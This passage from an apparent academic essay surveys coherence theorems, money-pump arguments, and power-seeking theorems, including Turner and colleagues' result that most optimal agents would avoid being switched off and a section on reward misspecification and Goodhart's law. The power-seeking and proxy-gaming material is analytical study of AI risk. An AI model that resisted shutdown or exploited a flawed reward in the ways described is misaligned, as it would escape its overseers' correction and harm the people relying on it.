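Yudkowsky also gives a money pump against agents that violate independence, adapted from a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the same as the first, except that there is only a 50% chance of getting to play. An expected utility maximiser takes the $5 million gamble in both cases if it values the extra $4 million at more than one-ninth of the first million, and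 in neither case if it values it at less.

A trader can exploit a player who has the popular preferences by setting a switch to "certain million" and announcing that a coin toss will decide whether the game takes place. Before the toss, the player pays a cent to move the switch to "gamble". If the game goes ahead, the player faces the first choice and pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved the player two cents if the game went ahead and one cent if it didn't.

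Foresight helps here too, because a player who expects to move the switch back has no reason to pay the first cent. A player who can make a binding commitment can pay one cent, leave the switch on "gamble" and get the 45% chance that looked better at the start. Neither player follows a dominated strategy, although the first has to give up a plan that it preferred.

### What Dutch books show about beliefs

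A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. A bookmaker asks them for one apple, and in return offers 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value the bets at 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept. But they get only 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, so they are certain to lose 0.2 apples.

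Similar bets enforce the rule for conditional probability. Suppose an agent will buy or sell three kinds of ticket at its own prices:

- A ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the street is icy.
- A ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the parcel breaks, with a refund if there is no ice.
- A ticket for $0.20 that pays $1 if there is ice and the parcel breaks.

Given the first two prices, the third ticket should cost 0.6 · 0.7 = $0.42, so its actual price is too low. Yudkowsky uses tickets like these to show how a trader can profit whatever happens. The trader sells the agent ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and buys ten of the third.

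| What happens | Ice tickets | Breakage-if-icy tickets | Ice-and-breakage tickets | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ice | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Ice, parcel intact | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | $1 |
| Ice, parcel broken | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | $1 |

The example assumes that the agent buys and sells bets at the same price, whereas bookmakers normally set different prices, and that gaining a dollar matters as much as losing one. Yudkowsky accepts that these assumptions are artificial and uses the bets as shorthand for a longer argument about apples.

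A more serious limitation is that Dutch books constrain only an agent's beliefs. They show that its degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and a related argument shows that it should update them in the standard way when it learns something. Neither argument shows that it should rank gambles by their average utility. The delivery robot that subtracts the variance from each gamble's average can have perfect probabilities and still violate independence. Similarly, a person can know the odds of success in two careers and still be torn between them.

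### Thornley's objection

According to Arbital's article *Coherence theorems*, such results generally show that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit one consistent ordering must be following dominated strategies. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem proves an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, and he examined those that people usually cite.

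The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from conditions on reasonable belief, constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes a loss function that already makes the agent's preferences complete and transitive.

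Thornley found that Omohundro's original proof mistakenly leaves out two assumptions, completeness and continuity. Because it leaves out completeness, it treats any set of preferences without cycles as a full ranking. Even critics of Omohundro missed these mistakes. For example, *AI prediction case study 5* questions whether AIs will re-express their goals as a utility function, but still describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as proof that every other kind of decision process is exploitable.

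Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than many later summaries of it. He describes its examples in a footnote as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and he refers readers to Wald for an actual theorem. But Wald's theorem starts with the assumption that Thornley disputes.

Some readers thought Thornley was defining "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since every theorem has assumptions. One of them proved a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a maximum price it would pay for each swap, which is negative if it would need payment to accept. If no loop of swaps has a total price above zero, then an agent that would pay to go from x to y and from y to z must demand payment to go from z back to x. Otherwise, the three prices would add up to more than zero. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out circular preferences, which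 is much less than expected utility maximisation requires. The two sides agreed about the mathematics, and their remaining dispute was largely about whether earlier authors had misled people.

### The money pump against completeness

In one of the talks, Omohundro defended completeness by arguing that the system might have to choose between any two outcomes, so it must be able to compare them: "It has to make a choice!" But an agent can choose arbitrarily and still have a preferential gap, like the person torn between two careers.

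Suppose a graduate has an offer from a law firm at $80,000 (A) and could swap it for a teaching job (B). The graduate has no preference between A and B, or between B and the same law job at $79,000 (A⁻).

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that uses such a gap, and Johan Gustafsson later analysed it. The graduate can keep A or give it up for a choice between B and A⁻. Giving up A is acceptable because the graduate doesn't prefer A to B, and then taking A⁻ is acceptable because the graduate doesn't prefer B to A⁻. A graduate who does both loses $1,000 a year for nothing. A graduate who tosses a fair coin at each step has a one in four chance of doing so. A graduate who is indifferent between A and B avoids the loss, because they prefer B to A⁻.

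The graduate can refuse these swaps without going against their preferences, unlike the diner in the pizza pump. Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. A graduate who follows this policy after giving up A refuses A⁻ and takes the teaching job. The graduate loses nothing by their own standards, since they never preferred A⁻ to B.

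The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent foresees its choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy forbids Y and leaves Z, which is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then by transitivity it also prefers X to Z. Since Y and Z are both worse than X, an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

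This proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Without foresight, the policy can fail. Suppose the graduate gives up A for B, the school unexpectedly closes, and the only jobs left are A⁻ and one that is even worse. The policy forbids both because they are worse than A. Thornley responds that such a loss reflects the agent's ignorance, not a defect in its preferences. This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to predict machines that will often face unexpected events. Thornley later became less confident that it is reasonable to assume advanced agents will know their future trades.

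### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Thornley by trying to supply the missing steps. If an agent has circular preferences, he would charge it a penny for each swap around the circle. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. Once completeness and transitivity were established, the rest of the argument would follow from Wald's theorem.

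Thornley gave two replies. The first is that an agent that follows the policy does object to swaps that would leave it worse off than before, even though it has no preference between the two goods being swapped. The second is that the penny pump establishes only acyclicity, the requirement that strict preferences never run in a circle. Transitivity is a stronger requirement, because an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, satisfies acyclicity and still violates transitivity.

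Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Whether a trader can exploit it depends on why it lacks that preference. If the agent is indifferent and starts with C, the trader can sell it B for C plus $1, then A for B plus $1. The trader then offers C plus $1 for A, and the agent accepts because the dollar breaks the tie. It now has C again and has lost $1. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, the extra dollar need not make it prefer C to A, so it can refuse the last swap.

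The trader could instead let the agent choose between A and C at the start. If it picks C, the trader sells it B for a cent and then A for another cent, so it ends up with A and two cents less. An agent with foresight avoids this by taking A immediately. But it would pay a cent to do so, even if it would have picked C had there been no later offers, which means it would pay to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but noted that it isn't dominated, because the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. This seems right, and it shows that avoiding dominated strategies is a weaker standard than behaving sensibly.

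Yudkowsky also argued that the objection was too weak, because a rock with no preferences can't follow a dominated strategy either, and nobody is worried about rocks. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and isn't dominated. Thornley's example was an agent with many abilities and a few gaps like the graduate's. Another participant objected that such an agent barely differs from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave very differently.

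AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to creatures whose choices could thwart their own preferences, so they can't show that a machine will have preferences in the first place.

### Gustafsson's money pumps

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to use money pumps to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Its pumps are meant to work even on agents that know in advance every trade they will face, so the argument doesn't depend on agents being short-sighted, as the diner in Yudkowsky's example is.

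Gustafsson's book supports the argument about AI less than it might seem to. He wants to show that rationality requires the axioms, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky want to predict what machines will do. A machine could violate a requirement of rationality for years if nobody exploited the violation. Gustafsson also notes that his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the pump for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can resist the others too, so the case for all four axioms depends on that pump.

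### Whether the gaps would last

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences might have its own reasons to complete them, even if nobody can exploit it. They picture the agent as a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects, and they argue that the members would gain by agreeing on bargains in advance.

Suppose the graduate has a 50% chance of holding job A⁻ and being offered B, and a 50% chance of holding B and being offered A. A graduate who always stays put is equally likely to end up with A⁻ or B, while one who accepts either offer is equally likely to end up with B or A. Accepting is clearly better because it replaces the chance of A⁻ with an equal chance of A and leaves the chance of B unchanged. A graduate who can commit beforehand to accepting should do so, and will then act as though A were better than B and B better than A⁻,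 as someone with a complete ranking would.

The two situations need not be equally likely. If the first has a probability of 0.8, the graduate can accept B a quarter of the time in that situation and always accept A in the second. The chance of B stays at 0.2, the chance of A rises from zero to 0.2, and the chance of A⁻ falls by 0.2.

This is probably the best argument that gaps are unstable, because it doesn't depend on a hostile trader. But it works only if the agent roughly knows which offers it will get, can bind itself, and cares about the odds across situations before it knows which one it is in. The agent will have made no bargain about choices it never anticipated. Different bargains could also favour different members of the committee, and therefore lead to different complete rankings, so an observer who knew that the agent would close its gaps still couldn't predict how.

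Sami Petersen formalized the opposing view, also in 2023, with a rule of choice for agents with incomplete preferences. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule through a known series of decisions avoids dominated outcomes. Petersen also examined a worry about policies like Thornley's. Each option an agent turns down restricts what it may choose later, so after enough choices it might behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen called this effect trammelling and argued that it need not eliminate the gaps in the agent's preferences.

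The two positions are compatible. Petersen shows that an agent can keep its gaps without following a dominated strategy, while Wentworth and Lorell describe circumstances in which the agent would do better, by its own standards, if it committed to closing them. Whether an agent keeps or closes its gaps will depend on how it plans and on what its designers built. This matters in practice to researchers who want to create gaps deliberately as a safety measure.

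### Bales on the cost of being unexploitable

In a separate 2023 analysis, the philosopher Adam Bales accepts more of the money-pump reasoning than Thornley does. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if "preference" just means how an agent is disposed to choose, but contends that the argument fails at three other points.

One is continuity. The robot from the earlier example, which won't accept any risk of injuring a pedestrian to deliver a parcel on time, would pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of injury, and the same cent to avoid a risk of 0.1% or 0.0001%. This isn't a certain loss, though it may look extravagant, because the robot gets a little extra safety for its money. Bales therefore calls it only "quasi-exploitation". An advanced system might well behave like this if it treated some outcomes as infinitely bad.

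Bales also doubts that advanced systems would always avoid exploitation. Incoherent preferences can be exploited only by somebody who knows about them, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Most real exploitation doesn't depend on the victim having incoherent preferences. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more, and states threaten force. A system trying to avoid losing money on the stock market would do better to learn about finance than to check its preferences for cycles.

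Removing every weakness is also infeasible, because an agent can't compute expected utilities exactly for any detailed model of the world, or always behave as though it had. Omohundro's self-improving machine may also have a reason not to fix circular preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it designs a successor that has no circular preferences and prefers A to C. The successor will pay to replace C with A. The original machine would regard this as paying to make things worse, since it prefers C to A.

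Bales adds suggestive evidence from company boards, which often decide by majority vote. Such votes can produce circular preferences even if every director is coherent. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, presumably because traders seldom get the chance to exploit the circle or because voting has other advantages. Some research on animals similarly suggests that many species come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. More intelligence may bring more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

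The third problem is that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so predicting what a machine will do requires further evidence about which utility functions it is likely to have.

Bales still gives the argument some weight. Designers and AI systems themselves will work to make AI more competent, and competition will encourage this. Some of this work will remove exploitable preferences, especially in situations that a system meets often or where people are likely to exploit it. This supports a modest expectation that advanced systems will approximate expected utility maximisers in familiar conditions. Bales suggests combining that expectation with game theory and looser ideas about goals.

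### What survives for each kind of agent

An agent with an explicit utility function needs none of this to be coherent. Suppose a trader tries to lead it around a circle from x to y to z and back to x, charging a fee worth f in utility for each swap. The agent accepts all three only if

u(y) − f ≥ u(x), u(z) − f ≥ u(y) and u(x) − f ≥ u(z).

Adding these inequalities gives −3f ≥ 0, which is false for any positive fee. The Allais pump also fails, because a maximiser satisfies independence and so prefers the same option before and after the coin toss.

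The guarantee depends on exact calculation and a fixed utility function. The robot that ignored differences in risk below one percentage point would pay a cent for each of the forty notches on its speed dial. If it preferred the bottom of the dial to the top, it would then pay another cent to go back, losing 41 cents in all. A robot whose designers keep revising its scores may pay to swap one way on Monday and back on Tuesday. If a learned scoring component gives 6 to one description of an outcome and 7 to another description of the same outcome, the robot will pay to swap the first for the second, even though they are the same outcome. Engineers can at least look for such faults in the scoring component.

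The guarantee also covers only what the utility function measures. No trader can exploit the robot that gives a broken parcel a 10 so that it ends up with fewer points, but the robot's owner still loses the parcels.

For an agent without an explicit utility function, the argument supports a much weaker prediction. If the agent is competent and has preferences that its choices can thwart, it will probably avoid obvious circles of trades in situations where they have often left it worse off. That doesn't show that its preferences are complete, and if they aren't, no single utility function captures all of them. The argument gives even less support to Omohundro's prediction that such an agent would write itself an explicit utility function, because the agent would also have to be able to redesign itself and have a reason to think the redesign is worthwhile. Researchers have to offer a particular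 language model the trades, for example, to find out how coherent it is.

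## What can be predicted from knowing an agent's utility function

Bales's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function also appears in earlier work by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah used it to argue that the theorems alone can't predict how an agent will behave.

### The twitching robot

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 point whenever the robot makes the movement it would normally make given its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Any other movement scores 0, as does every movement after it, so that the robot can't gain by breaking the pattern to keep itself running longer. Over 100 movements the robot scores 100 and any other behaviour scores less, so the robot perfectly maximises this utility function.

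The same method works for the diner who paid a cent to swap pizza slices in a circle and end up with the original one. A utility function that scores whole histories can give its highest score to exactly that series of swaps. If more money is always better, a function that scores only the final slice and the money left over can't rank those swaps highest, because the diner could have kept the original slice and the cent. So the theorems rule out behaviour only when the utility function is restricted in what it can depend on.

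The axioms do not impose that restriction. Scoring only final outcomes also leaves out things people value about how an outcome comes about, such as whether a trial was fair.

Another possible restriction is that the function must be simple. Suppose the twitching robot receives one of two sensor readings before each movement. By the twentieth movement it could have received any of about a million (2²⁰) sequences of readings, and its function needs an entry for each. An observer would have to know the robot's behaviour already to write a function that predicts it. The delivery robot's function has only three entries, which determine its choice between any two lotteries over its three outcomes.

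The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes. It proposes asking instead whether modelling the object as a maximiser is a good idea. If it is, the object's behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

Shah (2019) concludes in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do not show that an agent must have goals, however intelligent it is. Shah still expects very capable systems to have goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically useful. Training is another reason to expect goals, since developers usually grade an agent on its results, and an agent that makes no progress scores poorly. Both reasons are claims about how people build AI systems, so they need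 separate evidence.

### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that Shah's argument shows only that coherence does not rule out any behaviour. Grace notes that coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace adds that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither person will let the car move. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

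Software could be in the same position. Grace describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. If the program's internal workings simply favour better memberships and more money, but weigh them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is paying an extra dollar a week for nothing it values, even though some utility function ranks this sequence first. The program and its makers then have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and competitors without it have an advantage.

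Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed on average. A repaired agent will probably resemble the old one but waste less effort working against itself. If it was willing to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated goal.

Suppose an agent will buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it for ten, so that it loses five blue balls on each round trip. It could stop the loss by settling on any single price between ten and fifteen, or by keeping the whole range and refusing to sell for less than it paid, as Thornley's policy suggests. An observer who is sure that the agent will fix the problem can predict that the losing round trips will end, but not whether the agent will buy a red ball for thirteen blue ones.

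Resolving a conflict doesn't always lead to more action, either. If one person in the second car wanted to climb the mountain and the other wanted to stay put, they might agree to stay put. Whether coherence makes an agent more active depends on what it wanted before, and Grace's claim is only about the average case.

Grace acknowledges limits to the pressure toward coherence. It may be weak, since humans still choose incoherently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. It may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, although the system's makers might still want to correct the system. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays also has no internal conflict to resolve.

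Grace is right that coherence can change what an observer should expect. But Grace's argument assumes an agent that already cares about ordinary things like money, and Shah's point was that the coherence theorems don't justify that assumption.

### What a written function adds

In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah sorts AI systems into three groups. Agents that optimise a known, definite utility function are clearly goal-directed, systems that maximise no simple function are not, and agents that are uncertain of their utility function and learn about it from people fall in between.

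The twitching-robot problem disappears for the first group, because engineers know the function before they see any behaviour. If the agent then does something the function doesn't predict, they know their model of the agent is wrong. An observer who fits the function afterwards can always adjust it to match the behaviour.

A written utility function also applies to situations that have never come up. Suppose an observer has watched the delivery robot for a month, and it has always taken the fast route, where 15% of parcels broke. If the observer sets "on time" at 10 and "broken" at 0, the fast route has an expected utility of 8.5, so the observer can infer only that "late" is worth no more than that. If roadworks then raise the breakage rate to 30%, the fast route's expected utility drops to 7. The observer can't tell whether the robot will switch, since "late" might be worth 6 or 8. An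 engineer who has read in the code that "late" is worth 6 knows that the robot will keep to the fast route.

Wei Dai, a commenter, counts this kind of reasoning as an advantage of goal-directed agents. Theory about them already exists, and researchers might one day use it to establish rigorously which designs are safe, whereas the alternatives would need a new theory. Shah largely agrees but doubts there is time for a formal solution, and is more optimistic about the alternatives because the problems with goal-directed agents are so well documented.

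### Foreseeable results, unforeseeable moves

Knowing an agent's goal can help predict the outcome even when an observer can't predict the agent's choices. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak chess player can't predict Kasparov's moves but still expects him to win. The forecast works because Kasparov responds to the position on the board, changing his plan when his opponent tries something unexpected but still playing for checkmate, so surprises have little effect on the result.

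However, the observer has to know the agent's goal to predict the outcome. If Kasparov is secretly letting a child win, his moves are just as hard to foresee, and an observer who thinks he is trying to win will predict the wrong winner.

Kasparov also has to be better than his opponent. The Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength, puts numbers on this. A player with a lead of d rating points has an expected score of

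1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. With no lead the expected score is 0.5, so knowing that both players want to win doesn't help to predict which of them will.

Outside chess, bad luck and physical obstacles can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. The delivery robot always picks the best route, but 15 in 100 parcels still break because it can't prevent the damage. A very capable agent with few opponents and plenty of time to recover from mistakes is the easiest to predict from its utility function.

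Even then, knowing the utility function lets an observer predict only the outcomes it scores. A spectator who is certain that Kasparov will win has little idea which pieces will be left on the board, since Kasparov will sacrifice any of them for checkmate. If a delivery robot's utility function scores only whether the parcel arrives, an observer can't use it to predict the condition of the flower beds along its route.

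### Three limits on prediction

Predicting an agent's choice from its utility function also requires knowing what it believes. With scores of 10, 6 and 0, the delivery robot takes the fast route only if it thinks that fewer than 40% of parcels break there. Suppose the company builds 100 identical robots, and each estimates the breakage rate by sending three parcels by the fast route and counting how many break. The true rate is 15%, but about six of the robots will see two or three parcels break and switch to the slow route. They will then learn nothing more about the fast route, so they may never switch back. Nobody could predict which robots would switch from the utility function alone, because all 100 have the same one.

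Even knowing an agent's utilities and beliefs may not be enough to predict its choices, because philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should choose. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a predictor that is never wrong. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would later hand over one paperclip, it has already given the agent 100. The agent can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told the prediction.

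Suppose the agent picks whichever action it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the one paperclip, because doing so is good evidence that it has the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing one over is a pure loss. An agent that expects its later self to reason like this pays the 90 and ends up with 9 paperclips. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it keeps the 90, hands over one regardless and ends up with 99. The two agents have the same utility function and the same initial beliefs.

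The second limit is the amount of computation required. With about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, the next five moves on each side can be played in roughly 590 trillion ways. A delivery robot with twenty stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion orders, which would take 77 years to check at a billion per second. Clever algorithms can solve a problem of that size quickly, but for larger problems the robot has to accept an approximate answer. Its choice then depends on its shortcuts and when it stops searching, as well as on its utility function. An observer can still predict the choice by running a copy of the program with the same inputs and random numbers, but will get the answer early only if the observer's computer is faster.

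The third limit is that a slight change in a number can change an agent's choice abruptly. The delivery robot switches from the fast route to the slow one when b, the score for a broken parcel, falls below about −16.7, because the fast route's expected utility, 8.5 + 0.15b, is then lower than the slow route's 6.

| Score for a broken parcel | Expected utility, fast route | Expected utility, slow route | Route taken | Parcels broken |
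|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 6 | Fast | 15% |
| −10 | 7 | 6 | Fast | 15% |
| −16.6 | 6.01 | 6 | Fast | 15% |
| −16.7 | 5.995 | 6 | Slow | 0% |
| −20 | 5.5 | 6 | Slow | 0% |

Lowering the score from 0 to −16.6 doesn't change the robot's behavior, but lowering it by another tenth of a point makes every delivery late and ends the breakages. The robot's expected utility falls only from 6.01 to 6, but customers will notice the change much more.

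A score of 0 is more than sixteen points from the threshold, so we can predict the route without knowing the score precisely. If the robot had hundreds of possible routes with similar expected utilities, it would usually be close to a threshold between some of them, and a rounding error could change its choice.

Engineers could smooth the jump by having the robot choose at random, with a higher probability for routes with higher expected utility. Under one common rule, the odds of the fast route are e^D to 1, where D is its expected utility minus the slow route's. The odds then change gradually as the score passes −16.7. But at a score of 0, where the original robot always took the fast route, the new one takes the slow route about 8% of the time.

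### What most maximisers would do

Some researchers try to predict what an agent will do without knowing its utility function. The reference article *instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. People who found it could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it, even without knowing its purpose, because many different goals would lead to a machine like that. Omohundro and Bostrom applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources.

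Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of this for reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent in a world with finitely many states, each with a reward, and ask which actions would be optimal if the rewards were different.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can turn left, which switches it off permanently, or right, into a hall with nine rooms. It can't stay in the corridor or the hall, and it can't leave a room once it enters. Its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. If every place has a different reward and we consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the places, "off" has the highest reward of the ten final destinations in 10% of the arrangements. In the other 90%, one of the rooms does, so turning right is optimal.

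The general theorem compares two choices, one leading to a set of destinations D and the other to a set E, where a destination is a long-run pattern of states that the agent can settle into. The theorem requires a symmetry, meaning that some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every destination in E into one in D. It also requires that the agent's other worthwhile destinations share no states with D or E. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour D as favour E.

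This is because making the same swaps among the rewards of an arrangement that favours E gives an arrangement that favours D, so each arrangement that favours E is matched with a different one that favours D. In the corridor, swapping "off" with any one of the rooms is enough, and the other eight rooms aren't needed.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Keeping options open therefore tends to give an agent more power.

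They also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of destinations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are unrelated to the usual score. By the same reasoning, most agents that are optimal for long-run average reward would avoid being switched off.

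This is a prediction about proportions of reward functions. In an environment with the right symmetry, we can predict which set of destinations an optimal agent would tend to prefer, but not what route it would take. Turner and colleagues also found an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

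"Most" here also means most arrangements of rewards, with each weighted equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem doesn't improve the predictions of someone who already knows the reward function. For example, if the designers of the corridor robot put the highest reward on "off", it will turn left.

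An engineer has to examine an agent's available actions as well as its utility function before applying a theorem about power to a particular system. A chess program might win more often if it could take over other computers, but it can only make chess moves. The delivery robot can choose between two routes but cannot resist its off switch.

### Gallow and other critics

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far power-seeking theorems bear on the chance that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. It describes instrumental convergence as roughly the claim that many kinds of agents will find power useful for their goals and so will pursue it.

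Gallow rejects the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful for the agent's goals. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology first.

Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are unknown and represents this by giving every possible course of the world a random score. The scores are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. If the agent makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one would keep it switched on.

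With three or more actions, a bias appears. Suppose the scores follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If an action could lead to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility has a standard deviation of

σ · √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ if its result is certain, but only σ/2 if it is a gamble that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The certain action is therefore more likely than a gamble to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If the agent chooses between one certain action and two such gambles, with no worlds in common, it picks the certain action about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30% of the time.

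Gallow doubts that this bias against leaving things to chance leads to the behaviour Bostrom describes. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, since it doesn't know what it will choose afterwards. And in a choice among three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being picked.

For series of choices, Gallow finds two further biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards actions that leave more choices for later. The second broadly agrees with the result from Turner and colleagues. In the corridor, random scores also send the robot to the right 90% of the time, because nine of the ten destinations are there and each of the ten is equally likely to score highest. But a robot that enters a hall with nine empty rooms gains choices, not resources or influence over anybody. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's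 prediction of catastrophe.

Other philosophers question different parts of the reasoning. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which conflicts with one of Gallow's biases. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An explicit utility function helps because an engineer can say that an action promotes the agent's goal if it raises expected utility.

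Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But Tarsney argues that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. For example, a van gives more power than a laboratory to an agent that wants to move parcels, but less to one that wants to cure a disease. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with complete control could have both the van and the laboratory.

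In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), a forum writer who disclaims expertise in the field, wants to abandon the concept. Arepo argues that people have used it too vaguely for it to have made real predictions, and that even on the most charitable reading, it predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Arepo also counts it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have a poor record, and thinks it still makes many AI safety researchers too confident that AI will take over.

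The charge of vagueness fits many informal versions of the idea, but Turner and colleagues and Gallow define exactly what they are counting. The complaint about prediction is harder to answer. Even if 90% of reward functions would send a robot to the right, a particular robot may have one of the other 10%. Someone who can read its reward function can tell whether it does by checking where the reward is highest.

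## What theory says about maximising the wrong utility function

An engineer can often predict an agent's actions from its reward function, but not whether the designers would be happy with them. The true utility is what the designers want, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in they give the agent. The proxy is misspecified when it differs from the true utility in a way that changes which actions score best.

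### Why the errors are consistent

Suppose the delivery company starts shipping glass, so a broken parcel is now worth −20, but nobody changes the robot's score of 0. The robot still calculates an expected utility of 8.5 for the fast route, but the true figure is now 5.5, below the slow route's 6. The robot therefore takes the fast route every time. Over 1,000 trips, it breaks about 150 parcels and loses 500 points of true utility compared with the slow route. A robot that chose its route by tossing a coin would lose only about 250. The coherent robot loses more because it makes the same mistake on every trip.

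The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. This test works when developers score each output directly, but it is too weak for gambles. As in the example of the walker's umbrella, the robot's scores rank the outcomes correctly and still lead to the wrong choice.

When the utility function is wrong, a better search can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a delivery robot with a better map finds a short cut through a playground, where 95% of parcels arrive on time and 5% break. Its formula scores the short cut at 9.5, higher than the other routes, so the robot takes it. This endangers children, but the formula doesn't include their safety. A robot that knew only the other two routes couldn't have made this mistake. The more options an agent can compare, the more likely it is to find one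 that scores well because of an error in the formula.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. According to the survey, proxies that developers fit to examples fail this way because heavy optimisation pushes an agent towards outputs that were rare in the examples, where the proxy is least accurate.

### When the formula leaves something out

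Suppose a planning program divides 100 hours a week between deliveries (a) and safety checks (b). The company values both, with diminishing returns, and its true utility is ln a + ln b, but the program's formula includes only a.

| Hours of deliveries (the proxy) | Hours of safety checks | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
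| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

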